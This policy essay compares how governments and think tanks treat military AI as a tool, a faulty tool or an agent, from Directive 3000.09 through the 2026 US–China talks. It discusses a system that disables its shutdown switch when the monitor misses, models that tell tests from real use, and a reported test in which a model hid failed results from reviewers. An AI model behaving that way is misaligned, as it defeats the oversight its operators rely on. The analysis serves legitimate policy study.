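If the monitor and the shutdown switch fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. But a system that resists correction could wait until the monitor missed something and then disable the switch. The switch would then almost always fail when the monitor did, so the two safeguards together would be little better than the monitor alone. Tests on ordinary faults would not reveal this. They would measure each failure rate correctly, but multiplying the rates would wrongly assume that the failures are independent.

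Some of the directive's safeguards would hold up better than others.

| Safeguard | Against a fault | Against a system that resists |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing | Finds faults that appear under test conditions | Weak if the system can tell a test from real use |
| Clear feedback to operators | Shows them that something has gone wrong | Weak if the system itself produces the feedback |
| Limits on time and area | Stop an attack from spreading | Strong if fuel or a separate device enforces them, weak if the system's own software does |
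| Deactivation by an operator | Works if the switch and the communications link work | Works only if the system cannot interfere with either |
| Rapid reprogramming | Removes a fault once engineers understand it | Works only if the system cannot block or evade the update |

Directive 3000.09 is more reassuring about the weapons it was written for than about software agents. A missile with misaligned goals would still run out of fuel, whereas software agents can run for months on a network without a similar physical limit.

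Someone who held the agent model could build on some parts of the directive. Testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", and designers must add mechanisms to prevent tampering by "unauthorized parties", meaning people. Engineers could use similar methods to keep a system away from its own controls, but the directive does not require them to.

The drafters wrote another testing rule with conventional machines in mind. After a software change, testers look for new "operating states" and may have to repeat their work if the "state transition matrix", which describes how a system can move between states, has changed. This suits a weapon with modes such as search, track and fire. But a large language model has no short list of modes to check, and the behaviour that matters may depend on how an instruction is worded.

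In 2023 officials were regulating weapons that showed no sign of resisting anyone. Requirements to guard against such resistance would have taken time and money, so it would be unfair to call their omission negligent. The argument for adding them now depends on how AI systems behave.

### What Congress required for 2026

Congress sets defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Section 1535 of the act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026 to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The deputy secretary, who can waive the weapons review, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who helps conduct it, lead the committee and are therefore also responsible for planning for AGI.

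The committee has to write policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The act does not define AGI, as Lawfare, a publication on national security law, points out. The bill first introduced in the U.S. Senate defined it as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Without a definition, the committee can decide for itself whether AGI is near or has already arrived.

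In this section, Congress told the committee of senior officials to study human override but did not require any AI system to allow it. The committee must assess how advanced AI could affect commanders, including their ability to oversee operations and people's ability to override the AI by technical, policy or other means. The guardrails it proposes must keep appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical" and prevent misuse. The section's discussion of threats covers adversaries who use AI. Officials could raise the subject of misaligned systems under the override clause, but the section does not require them to.

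It is also unclear whether the committee exists. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the department had set it up or that it had met. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the law does not require the department to announce either step. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee and suggested that it focus on competition with China. The committee has no staff or budget of its own. It must meet every three months, and Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. The deputy secretary must publish the report's unclassified part.

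Section 1533 of the same act covers AI that the Pentagon already uses. A team has until June 2027 to create a standard way of assessing models, and until January 2028 to assess the major ones, defined as those with at least 500 users a year that are not used solely for research and testing. Basumallik and colleagues observe that this definition could exclude some of the most powerful systems. The assessments would cover an office chatbot but might miss an experimental agent with 20 users, where a loss of control could be more likely to begin.

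In Section 1513, Congress directs the department to set security standards for AI suppliers and to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefit of reducing security risks. In his January memo, Hegseth declared the outcome of that kind of comparison in advance. The risks that Congress lists include insiders, poisoned data and tampering, all of which start with a person.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

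In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disagreed over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

The Pentagon's case was mainly about authority. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can easily overrule a company's terms of service. Officials said they had no plans for illegal surveillance or for weapons without human involvement, and that existing law and policy, including Directive 3000.09, already governed both. On this view, a supplier's extra limits added little protection and risked forcing a commander to negotiate with a company during an operation. An army needs to know that the equipment it depends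 on will work in every lawful mission, including ones the manufacturer dislikes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government makes military decisions. He argued that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with personal data, much of which agencies can buy. He also said that the best current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be necessary for national defence. A manufacturer that knows its product's weaknesses has some duty to refuse a use it thinks unsafe.

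Anthropic and the Pentagon both treated Claude as a tool and argued about who commands it. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because the model would make mistakes, as a faulty tool does. The Pentagon feared that the tool would obey its manufacturer. Neither side's main argument was that Claude might pursue its own goals, although Anthropic has published a good deal about that possibility elsewhere.

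The two sides disagreed less about reliability than their quarrel suggests. If Amodei was right that current models are not reliable enough, the Pentagon's own tests should show it, and the senior reviewers should then reject the weapon. The remaining question was whether a supplier should trust a review that an official can waive. The department, in turn, could fairly ask why a company should keep its veto once a weapon has passed the tests.

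The contract dispute also exposed a problem with treating AI as a tool. Developers train models to refuse some requests, so a model may refuse an officer's lawful order. The developer designed this as a safety feature, but to the officer it looks much like a system that resists its operator. Removing the training is the obvious remedy, but it increases the risk of misuse.

The administration responded in June with NSPM-11. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), the memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

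The White House also gave Hegseth 90 days, which ran out in early September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ensure the adoption of "AI systems that respect the chain of command". Read literally, the phrase treats AI as an agent, since only something that can disrespect the chain of command needs such a rule. After the dispute with Anthropic, it more likely means that no supplier should interfere with an officer's control of an AI system. The wording could still help testers who want to know whether a model follows orders when nobody is monitoring it.

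### Proposals for fiscal 2027

Anthropic's two limits soon reappeared in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next NDAA, finished on 10 June. The draft would bar the military from applying lethal force with AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" and from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links these clauses to the company's concerns. The draft would in effect move the limits from a supplier's contract into law, which would address the Pentagon's complaint that a private company had set them.

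The draft is also more specific about what "human judgment" requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end its operation and fall back on manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. The weapon would have to give them adequate monitoring data, and the military would keep records of target selection. Some of this comes from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

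A fail-safe that returns control to a person fits the agent model better than a simple off switch, because a good fail-safe works without the system's cooperation. But the committee's stated aim is for weapons to function "as anticipated" against adaptive adversaries, so the opponent in its tests is still a foreign enemy. The Pentagon's testing office would check this, but the department's budget request cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

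An incident repository is the proposal most likely to produce evidence. It would hold data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which Hegseth's January memo left out of its measures. Investigators could search it for patterns that no single unit would notice, such as the same model exceeding its instructions in several military commands. Its value would depend on people noticing the behaviour and being willing to report it.

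The committee would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which is the draft's only categorical ban on a use of AI in weapons. The ban fits all three models, since nobody wants AI to start a nuclear war, whether they see it as a tool, a faulty tool or an agent. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

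Even so, the senators largely endorsed autonomous weapons in the draft and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) places a section on building an "ecosystem" for AI agents "at scale and speed" directly before one on security standards for those agents. Like the 2021 national security commission, the committee treats wide adoption and careful engineering as compatible.

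The House draft is looser and would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, with procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force by AI. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft does not directly address the existing waiver, so the deputy secretary might still be able to waive the senior review in an emergency. Section 1061 of the 2026 act already requires the department to report each waiver to Congress within 30 days and explain it.

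By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). In July, senators had voted 50 to 46 in favour of taking up the Senate bill, but the motion failed because such motions normally need 60 votes (LegiScan, 2026, *US SB4784*). The two chambers still have to agree on a text, so these provisions are Senate proposals and do not bind the Pentagon.

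### AI models as controlled goods

Besides NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 on the most capable commercial models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the order's "voluntary framework", which would give the government access to such models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

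Governments use export controls to keep weapons, parts and technical knowledge from foreign rivals. Applying these controls to an AI model treats it as a tool, a valuable and dangerous good, and regulates who receives it. The controls do little against a model that acts outside human direction, because it could do so inside its developer's own data centre without being exported. Withdrawing a model would limit how many copies are in use and how many people could misuse them, so it could reduce the damage from a misaligned model, but only as a side effect.

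Early access is more flexible, because government testers could use the 30 days to check whether a model helps with cyberattacks or to look for signs that it evades its operators. The published accounts of the order and the export action mostly concern access, timing and recipients, and they do not establish that fear of losing control was a reason for either measure. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework, which makes this difficult to check.

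The concern seems to have reached the White House. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*, reported in August on joint work between officials and AI companies, which lawmakers criticised as part of an "ad-hoc" strategy. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that in September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. If officials are preparing for models that escape control, much of that work relies on private arrangements, which Congress cannot easily inspect and a later administration could drop without repealing anything.

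## Strategies of China, Britain, NATO and other governments

Civilian officials in China and Britain have written more plainly than their American counterparts that people could lose control of advanced AI. The armed forces of both countries mostly want AI as equipment, and want it soon, so each government models AI in more than one way.

### China's armed forces and the 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for the armed forces to adopt the technology quickly for command decisions, simulated exercises and weapons.

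The Chinese plan's drafters expected AI to disrupt jobs, privacy, law and social ethics, and asked for monitoring and early warning to keep it "controllable". The word is ambiguous. Chinese officials have long used it for technology that no foreign supplier can cut off or tamper with, so a controllable system could be one that China makes itself, one that regulators can supervise, or one that its operators can stop. Only the last sense bears on the agent model, and little else in the plan suggests that the drafters meant it. They worried about falling behind and about AI's side effects on society, and they proposed regulation alongside rapid growth, so the plan combines the tool and faulty-tool models.

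The People's Liberation Army uses the term "intelligentized" warfare for a stage of war in which AI is built into sensors, weapons and command. In *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 study for the Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania found that some Chinese military thinkers expected machines eventually to fight too fast for people to follow. An officer who believes this has a reason to hand more decisions to machines, since a commander who approves each one may lose to an enemy who doesn't. Yudkowsky's 2012 argument about speed applies here almost unchanged.

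*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in which officers and defence researchers worry about poor data, vulnerable networks, weak testing and systems that commanders cannot trust. All of these are faults in equipment that engineers could in principle fix. The articles are part of a debate, though, and the army keeps most of its doctrine secret, so they are better evidence of what officers are allowed to discuss than of what they have orders to do.

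China's national security white paper of May 2025 makes political security, chiefly the Communist Party's rule, the foundation of all other kinds of security, and treats AI as one of the newer fields that the state must protect. A chatbot that criticises the party, an American chip embargo and a system that escapes its operators could all count as threats in that field, so the paper doesn't settle whether AI is a tool or an agent.

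### Loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework

The clearest Chinese description of AI as an agent is in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). TC260, the committee that sets China's national cybersecurity standards, released it in September 2024. Near the end of a long list of risks, the framework describes a future AI that might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. It lists this risk under ethics, far from the sections on faulty models and stolen data.

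A year later, the committee ranked the same danger much higher in version 2.0. China Daily (2025) reported that the new version adds a governing principle that pairs trustworthy use of AI with preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap". Wang said the core aim had shifted from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and that humanity's long-term survival is among the things at stake.

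Version 2.0 also uses "loss of control" to describe a form of misuse. It lists loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk, meaning that AI could help people obtain that knowledge. This use fits the tool model, so counting every instance of the phrase would overstate how often the committee meant AI escaping human control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, distinguish loss of control from misuse and find growing concern about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter.

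The framework's safeguards are more conventional than the danger it describes. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards project, describes detailed technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life, from development to use. The framework also calls for people to keep the final decision in critical uses and to be able to cut a system off in an emergency. These measures suit a faulty tool, but a cut-off helps against a system that tries to take control from people only if the system cannot interfere with it. The Pentagon's "governable" principle has the same weakness.

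The committee also did not recommend delay. An official at China's national computer emergency response centre said that version 2.0 of the framework balances innovation with governance, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. A standards committee cannot set the pace of a national industry, and its framework is guidance that does not bind the army.

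### How far to believe the civilian texts

Western analysts disagree about how much weight to give China's warnings. Sheehan and Singer, at the Carnegie Endowment, read the framework as a comprehensive account of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley were far less reassured. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, a 2023 Foreign Affairs article, they cited the Chinese state's record with other hazardous technologies to argue that an accident was the greatest danger.

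Sceptics can argue that version 2.0 was also meant for foreign readers. TC260 published it in Chinese and English together, and the official at the emergency response centre linked it to cooperation in international bodies. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so it would gain if fear of AI slowed American companies. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is also courting other countries with open-source AI. Nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it, so this is an odd policy for a government that seriously expects models to escape human control.

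There is also evidence on the other side. Wang's commentary appeared on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, where most readers would be Chinese officials and companies. The party also has its own reason to fear AI as an agent, because its leaders don't tolerate rival centres of power and would not want an AI system to become one. But the same motive leads them to police what chatbots say about the party, and they can describe both efforts as keeping AI under control.

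Part of the disagreement is about whose beliefs are being discussed. Engineers on a standards committee can sincerely fear losing control of AI while the country's leaders refuse to give anything up to prevent it. A decision that sacrificed something, such as a regulator holding back a profitable Chinese model because it resisted correction in tests, would be better evidence of the leaders' views. The framework does not require any regulator to hold back such a model.

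### British defence policy

Britain put the agent model into an official strategy before China did. Its National AI Strategy of September 2021 said the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". The strategy was a civilian document, mostly about growing the AI industry.

The Ministry of Defence published its Defence AI Strategy nine months later. The ministry treated AI as a way to become the world's most effective, efficient, trusted and influential defence organisation for its size. In the accompanying policy, it promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which is about as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". The policy's other principles concern reliability, bias and whether users understand their systems, so it fits the faulty-tool model.

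The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 leans further toward the tool model. It recommended a "digital targeting web" by 2027, connecting sensors, commanders and weapons so that forces can strike faster. It also recommended an army in which crewed vehicles and aircraft make up about a fifth of the mix, and reusable drones and single-use munitions make up the rest. Britain has good reason to hurry, because its army is small and it has seen drones reshape the war in Ukraine. But a targeting web would also let a single software fault or misaligned agent affect many weapons.

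British ministers have also used "control" in the Chinese sense. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called for a "decisive move" towards backing British technology companies. The headline of the government's announcement, which appears in Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026), presents this as a matter of national security. In *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* in June, she called AI an engine of "hard power", said five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's computing capacity for it, and proposed "greater sovereign control" as the remedy. This kind of control concerns who owns the technology, and a country that had it in full could still be unable to stop its own AI systems.

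### The AI Security Institute and the "Manchester Compact"

On 30 November 2026, five months after that speech, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, used the word in its other sense. He told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Ministers founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025 to stress security threats.

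The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their letter at length. De Zoete and Burnikell were mainly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human involvement. Development could then speed up and pass to the machines while people become less able to monitor them. They concluded that AI could outgrow oversight "on the current course", but said they were highly uncertain about this.

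The institute found in its own tests that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers and, in 85 per cent of runs, suspected it was being examined. This is one reason for concern, because a government that relies on tests before release needs a model to behave the same way during tests as after release. At best, 15 per cent of these runs meet that condition, and a model that gives no sign of suspicion may still have noticed the test.

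Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", with four guardrails. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists them:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

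The last guardrail treats AI as a tool that the wrong person might use. The middle two would work for both faulty and misaligned machines. The first is the hardest to meet, and it conflicts with the letter that prompted it. If nobody knows how to make a model act consistently as its developers intend, no government can promise that its companies' models will do so. A government could promise not to build systems that people can no longer check and stop, but Burnham set no such limit and did not ask for a pause. He called self-improvement a "tipping point" and proposed standards, transparency and outside evaluation.

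Burnham's timetable is also slow for the danger he described. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, and G20 leaders meet that November. According to figures the institute cited, Anthropic's AI led under 1 per cent of the company's research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, 15 months before that summit. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham acknowledged the world couldn't wait that long. The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December 2026.

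His caution is defensible. Britain has a respected testing institute but none of the largest AI companies, so a British pause would achieve little if American and Chinese developers carried on. Agreed testing standards could also make a later limit possible, because states need a shared way to recognise dangerous systems before they can restrict them. Still, his remarks come closer to the agent model than those of any other head of government discussed here, and the advice he drew from it was to measure and consult. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, which could at least decide whether his rule applies to the Ministry of Defence's targeting web.

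### NATO and France

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in July 2024. The allies kept six principles of responsible use, which closely resemble the Pentagon's and likewise rely on people being able to switch AI systems off. The revision responds to generative AI, which produces text, images and software on request, and gives more attention to disinformation and to adversaries' use of AI. It also calls for shared testing across the alliance.

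The NATO allies wanted to adopt AI faster and thought testing would help, much as the American national security commission did in 2021. They modelled AI as a tool that could fail when they used it and that adversaries could also use. NATO decides by consensus, so its strategy contains only what all 32 governments could accept. An unusual theory about machines was therefore unlikely to appear in it, and the lack of any mention of AI resisting shutdown is little evidence of what any one ally thinks.

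France has gone further on one class of weapon. In April 2021 its Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, distinguished weapons with some autonomous functions from "fully autonomous" lethal ones. The committee defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own operating rules and take on missions without any assessment by commanders. It advised France to reject such weapons because they would break the chain of command, and to continue with partial autonomy. Few military texts describe a machine that sets its own tasks and then recommend rejecting it. France had little to lose by doing so, however, because the committee doubted that any army would find such a weapon useful.

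### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, began an official dialogue on AI in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). On 20 September, economic officials from both countries discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China*, 2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, where he and President Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

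US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that he did not commit to slowing AI development.

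Xi raised loss of control in general terms when he told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, carries this official Chinese account, in which Trump asks for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that he had also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

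The alert channel could be useful under any of the three models. A government might use it to report that criminals had stolen a model, that a military system had malfunctioned near a border, or that an agent was copying itself across foreign networks. A prompt warning matters most in the last case, because the country under attack could otherwise mistake it for an act of war. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The government sending an alert would also have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival, perhaps while that failure was still exposing its secrets.

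The most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting concerns the use of force. Bessent said both presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's term for AI). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes narrower statements from the same interview, in which the rule applies to "major" military actions and to launching them. Under those versions, a commander could approve an operation and leave AI to choose every target. The Chinese account of the meeting contains no agreement on military decisions, only Xi's broader appeal. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment to keep any decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

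Bessent spoke of a machine that makes decisions, which sounds like the agent model, but his safeguard was a person who approves what it proposes. That protects against bad advice and hasty escalation, but it would do little about an AI system that acted without asking or shaped the information the person relied on. He also said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, which locates the danger in who holds the technology.

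Misuse may be easier for the US and China to discuss than misalignment. R. David Edelman, who spent seven years in unofficial US–China talks on AI and national security, discussed those talks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), where the shared concerns are cyber and biological risks. Both governments can oppose bioterrorism without admitting any doubt about their own AI systems. To discuss misalignment seriously, they would have to compare how well their best models follow instructions, which is close to a military secret.

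### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts especially harmful arms. They asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an international instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The United States has preferred non-binding measures, and Russia has resisted binding rules.

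The experts' 2025 working text defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and attack it without a person intervening. States would have to keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control", for example by limiting the kinds of target, the area and the length of an operation. The drafters assume that control is something a state either exercises or neglects. They were trying to stop armies from choosing to delegate too much, and they did not discuss a weapon that works against its limits. Like the Pentagon's directive, the text leaves out AI that is not part of a weapon.

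In these talks in 2018, China described AI in terms closer to the agent model. It supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons with all five of the features it listed. One was that nobody could terminate the weapon once it had started, and another was that it could learn and expand its abilities beyond human expectations. Critics replied that no army would want such a weapon, so the ban would not cover anything China was actually developing. The definition shows how a government can describe an uncontrollable AI accurately and use that description to protect its other weapons from a ban.

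### Which governments name AI itself as a danger

Civilian bodies name AI itself as a source of danger more readily than defence ministries do, partly because their work differs. The AI Security Institute tests general models from private companies and has seen them hide results, whereas a defence ministry buys systems for set tasks and would have to answer for losing a war. Only the French and Chinese positions on fully autonomous weapons advise going without a system, and neither country much wanted to build those weapons.

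| Text | Who wrote it | Is AI itself a source of danger? | Advice on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI plan, 2017 | Cabinet | Mainly through effects on society | Lead the world by 2030 |
| Chinese military writing | Officers and defence researchers | As unreliable equipment | Adopt AI and fix its faults |
| China's position on autonomous weapons, 2018 | Diplomats | Yes, for one narrow class of weapon | Ban the use of that class |
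| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | Civilian standards committee | Yes; it might seize control | Innovate, with safeguards at each stage |
| UK National AI Strategy, 2021 | Civilian ministers | Yes, as a long-term risk | Grow the industry |
| UK Defence AI Strategy, 2022, and Strategic Defence Review, 2025 | Defence ministry and outside reviewers | As unreliable equipment | Adopt faster |
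| AI Security Institute letter and Burnham's remarks, 2026 | Civilian testers and the prime minister | Yes; it could outgrow oversight | Agree standards and checks; no pause |
| NATO AI strategy, 2024 | Allied governments | As unreliable equipment | Adopt faster, with shared testing |
| French ethics opinion, 2021 | Defence advisory committee | Yes, for fully autonomous weapons | Reject that class, develop partial autonomy |

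## Think-tank strategies for winning or deterring an AI race

Officials who call AI a race rarely explain what the winner would get, but writers outside government have tried to. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert statements about advanced AI into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence and then die out or lose power permanently. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of the work people do, with risks such as unemployment and mass manipulation, but does not upend the military balance or end civilisation.

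People who hold the dominance and extinction doctrines mostly agree about the technology. They expect superintelligence soon, and they expect AI systems to speed up AI research. They disagree about whether the builders will be able to control superintelligence, so those who hold the dominance doctrine model it as a tool, while those who hold the extinction doctrine model it as an agent. A strategist who changed their mind only about control would have to switch from advising a government to build superintelligence first to advising it to prevent anyone from building it.

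The replacement doctrine fits many official texts better, including some that promise "dominance". One example is the 2025 AI Action Plan, whose proposals do not depend on a belief in superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues also found that many experts avoid committing to a single doctrine.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest argument for dominance in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays from June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. According to Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, and he later founded an AI investment fund.

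In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AGI by about 2027, after which companies would run many copies of it as AI researchers. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimates that these copies could make ten years of algorithmic progress in less than one. This would be equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and would result in superintelligence. He considers several bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computers for experiments, but thinks none would definitively slow the process.

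In *The free world must prevail*, the chapter on strategy, Aschenbrenner expects AGI to speed up algorithmic research and superintelligence then to speed up weapons development. He illustrates the military advantage of a technological lead with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead defeated it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

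He expects AI to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade, which is at least ten times the normal speed. By a rough calculation, a lead of two or three years would then be worth at least 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, enough to reproduce the gap between the coalition and Iraq.

Aschenbrenner also says a lead of a few months could be decisive, but the calculation supports this less well. If progress is ten times faster than normal, a two-month lead equals 20 months of normal progress, and armies whose equipment is 20 months apart are fairly evenly matched. A lead of a few months would be decisive only if progress were much faster still, or if one new capability could win the war by itself. He suggests that hacking could do this by shutting down an enemy's armed forces, but the Gulf War is not evidence for that.

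He thinks the lead would overcome even nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. An attacker would have to destroy almost every warhead on the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal, while the defender used decoys, moved its weapons at random and disconnected them from networks. If Fearon is right, the winner of the AI race could become much richer and stronger but could not safely invade a nuclear power.

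### Where alignment fits in

In another chapter, *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner calls the control of systems much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable problem. Developers now have people rate a model's answers, and training reinforces the answers they liked. This stops working when the raters can't judge the work, such as a million lines of code in a programming language the system invented. He models AI as an agent when he adds that systems trained by trial and error on long tasks may learn to lie or seek power because those strategies succeed.

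He proposes that researchers first align systems only somewhat smarter than people, using methods such as AI assistants that help people check other AI systems, and then have those systems do the research needed to align their far more capable successors. In case this failed, developers would keep the systems on isolated computers, monitor them with other models and remove dangerous biological knowledge from their training. He would also prefer to have superintelligence design weapons in isolation rather than operate them, but he expects that militaries will have to use it directly fairly soon.

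Aschenbrenner is less cautious in his strategy chapter, where he warns that a dictator with superintelligence could command robot soldiers and police "programmed to be perfectly obedient". But if nobody yet knows how to make such systems follow instructions, a dictator who rushed to build them would have the same problem. A reckless Chinese victory might then end in the same disaster as a reckless American one, not in a permanent dictatorship. Aschenbrenner's case for winning depends on alignment being hard enough that extra time matters, but easy enough that a hurried rival would still end up with obedient machines. That combination is possible, but he gives little reason to expect it.

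Unlike those who hold the extinction doctrine, he thinks misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk". He worries more about new weapons, destructive wars and lasting authoritarian rule.

### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner's most original proposal is to treat a lead as something the United States could spend. At a critical moment it might delay for six months, or move much of its computing power from making systems more capable to making them safer. Suppose its lead is L months, the safety work takes s months, and it needs to stay at least m months ahead to feel secure. It can afford the work if

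L − s ≥ m

A six-month delay would cut a 24-month lead over China to 18 months, but it would put China four months ahead if the lead were only two months. Aschenbrenner concludes that a two-month lead leaves "no margin at all for safety", and that racing now makes caution possible later.

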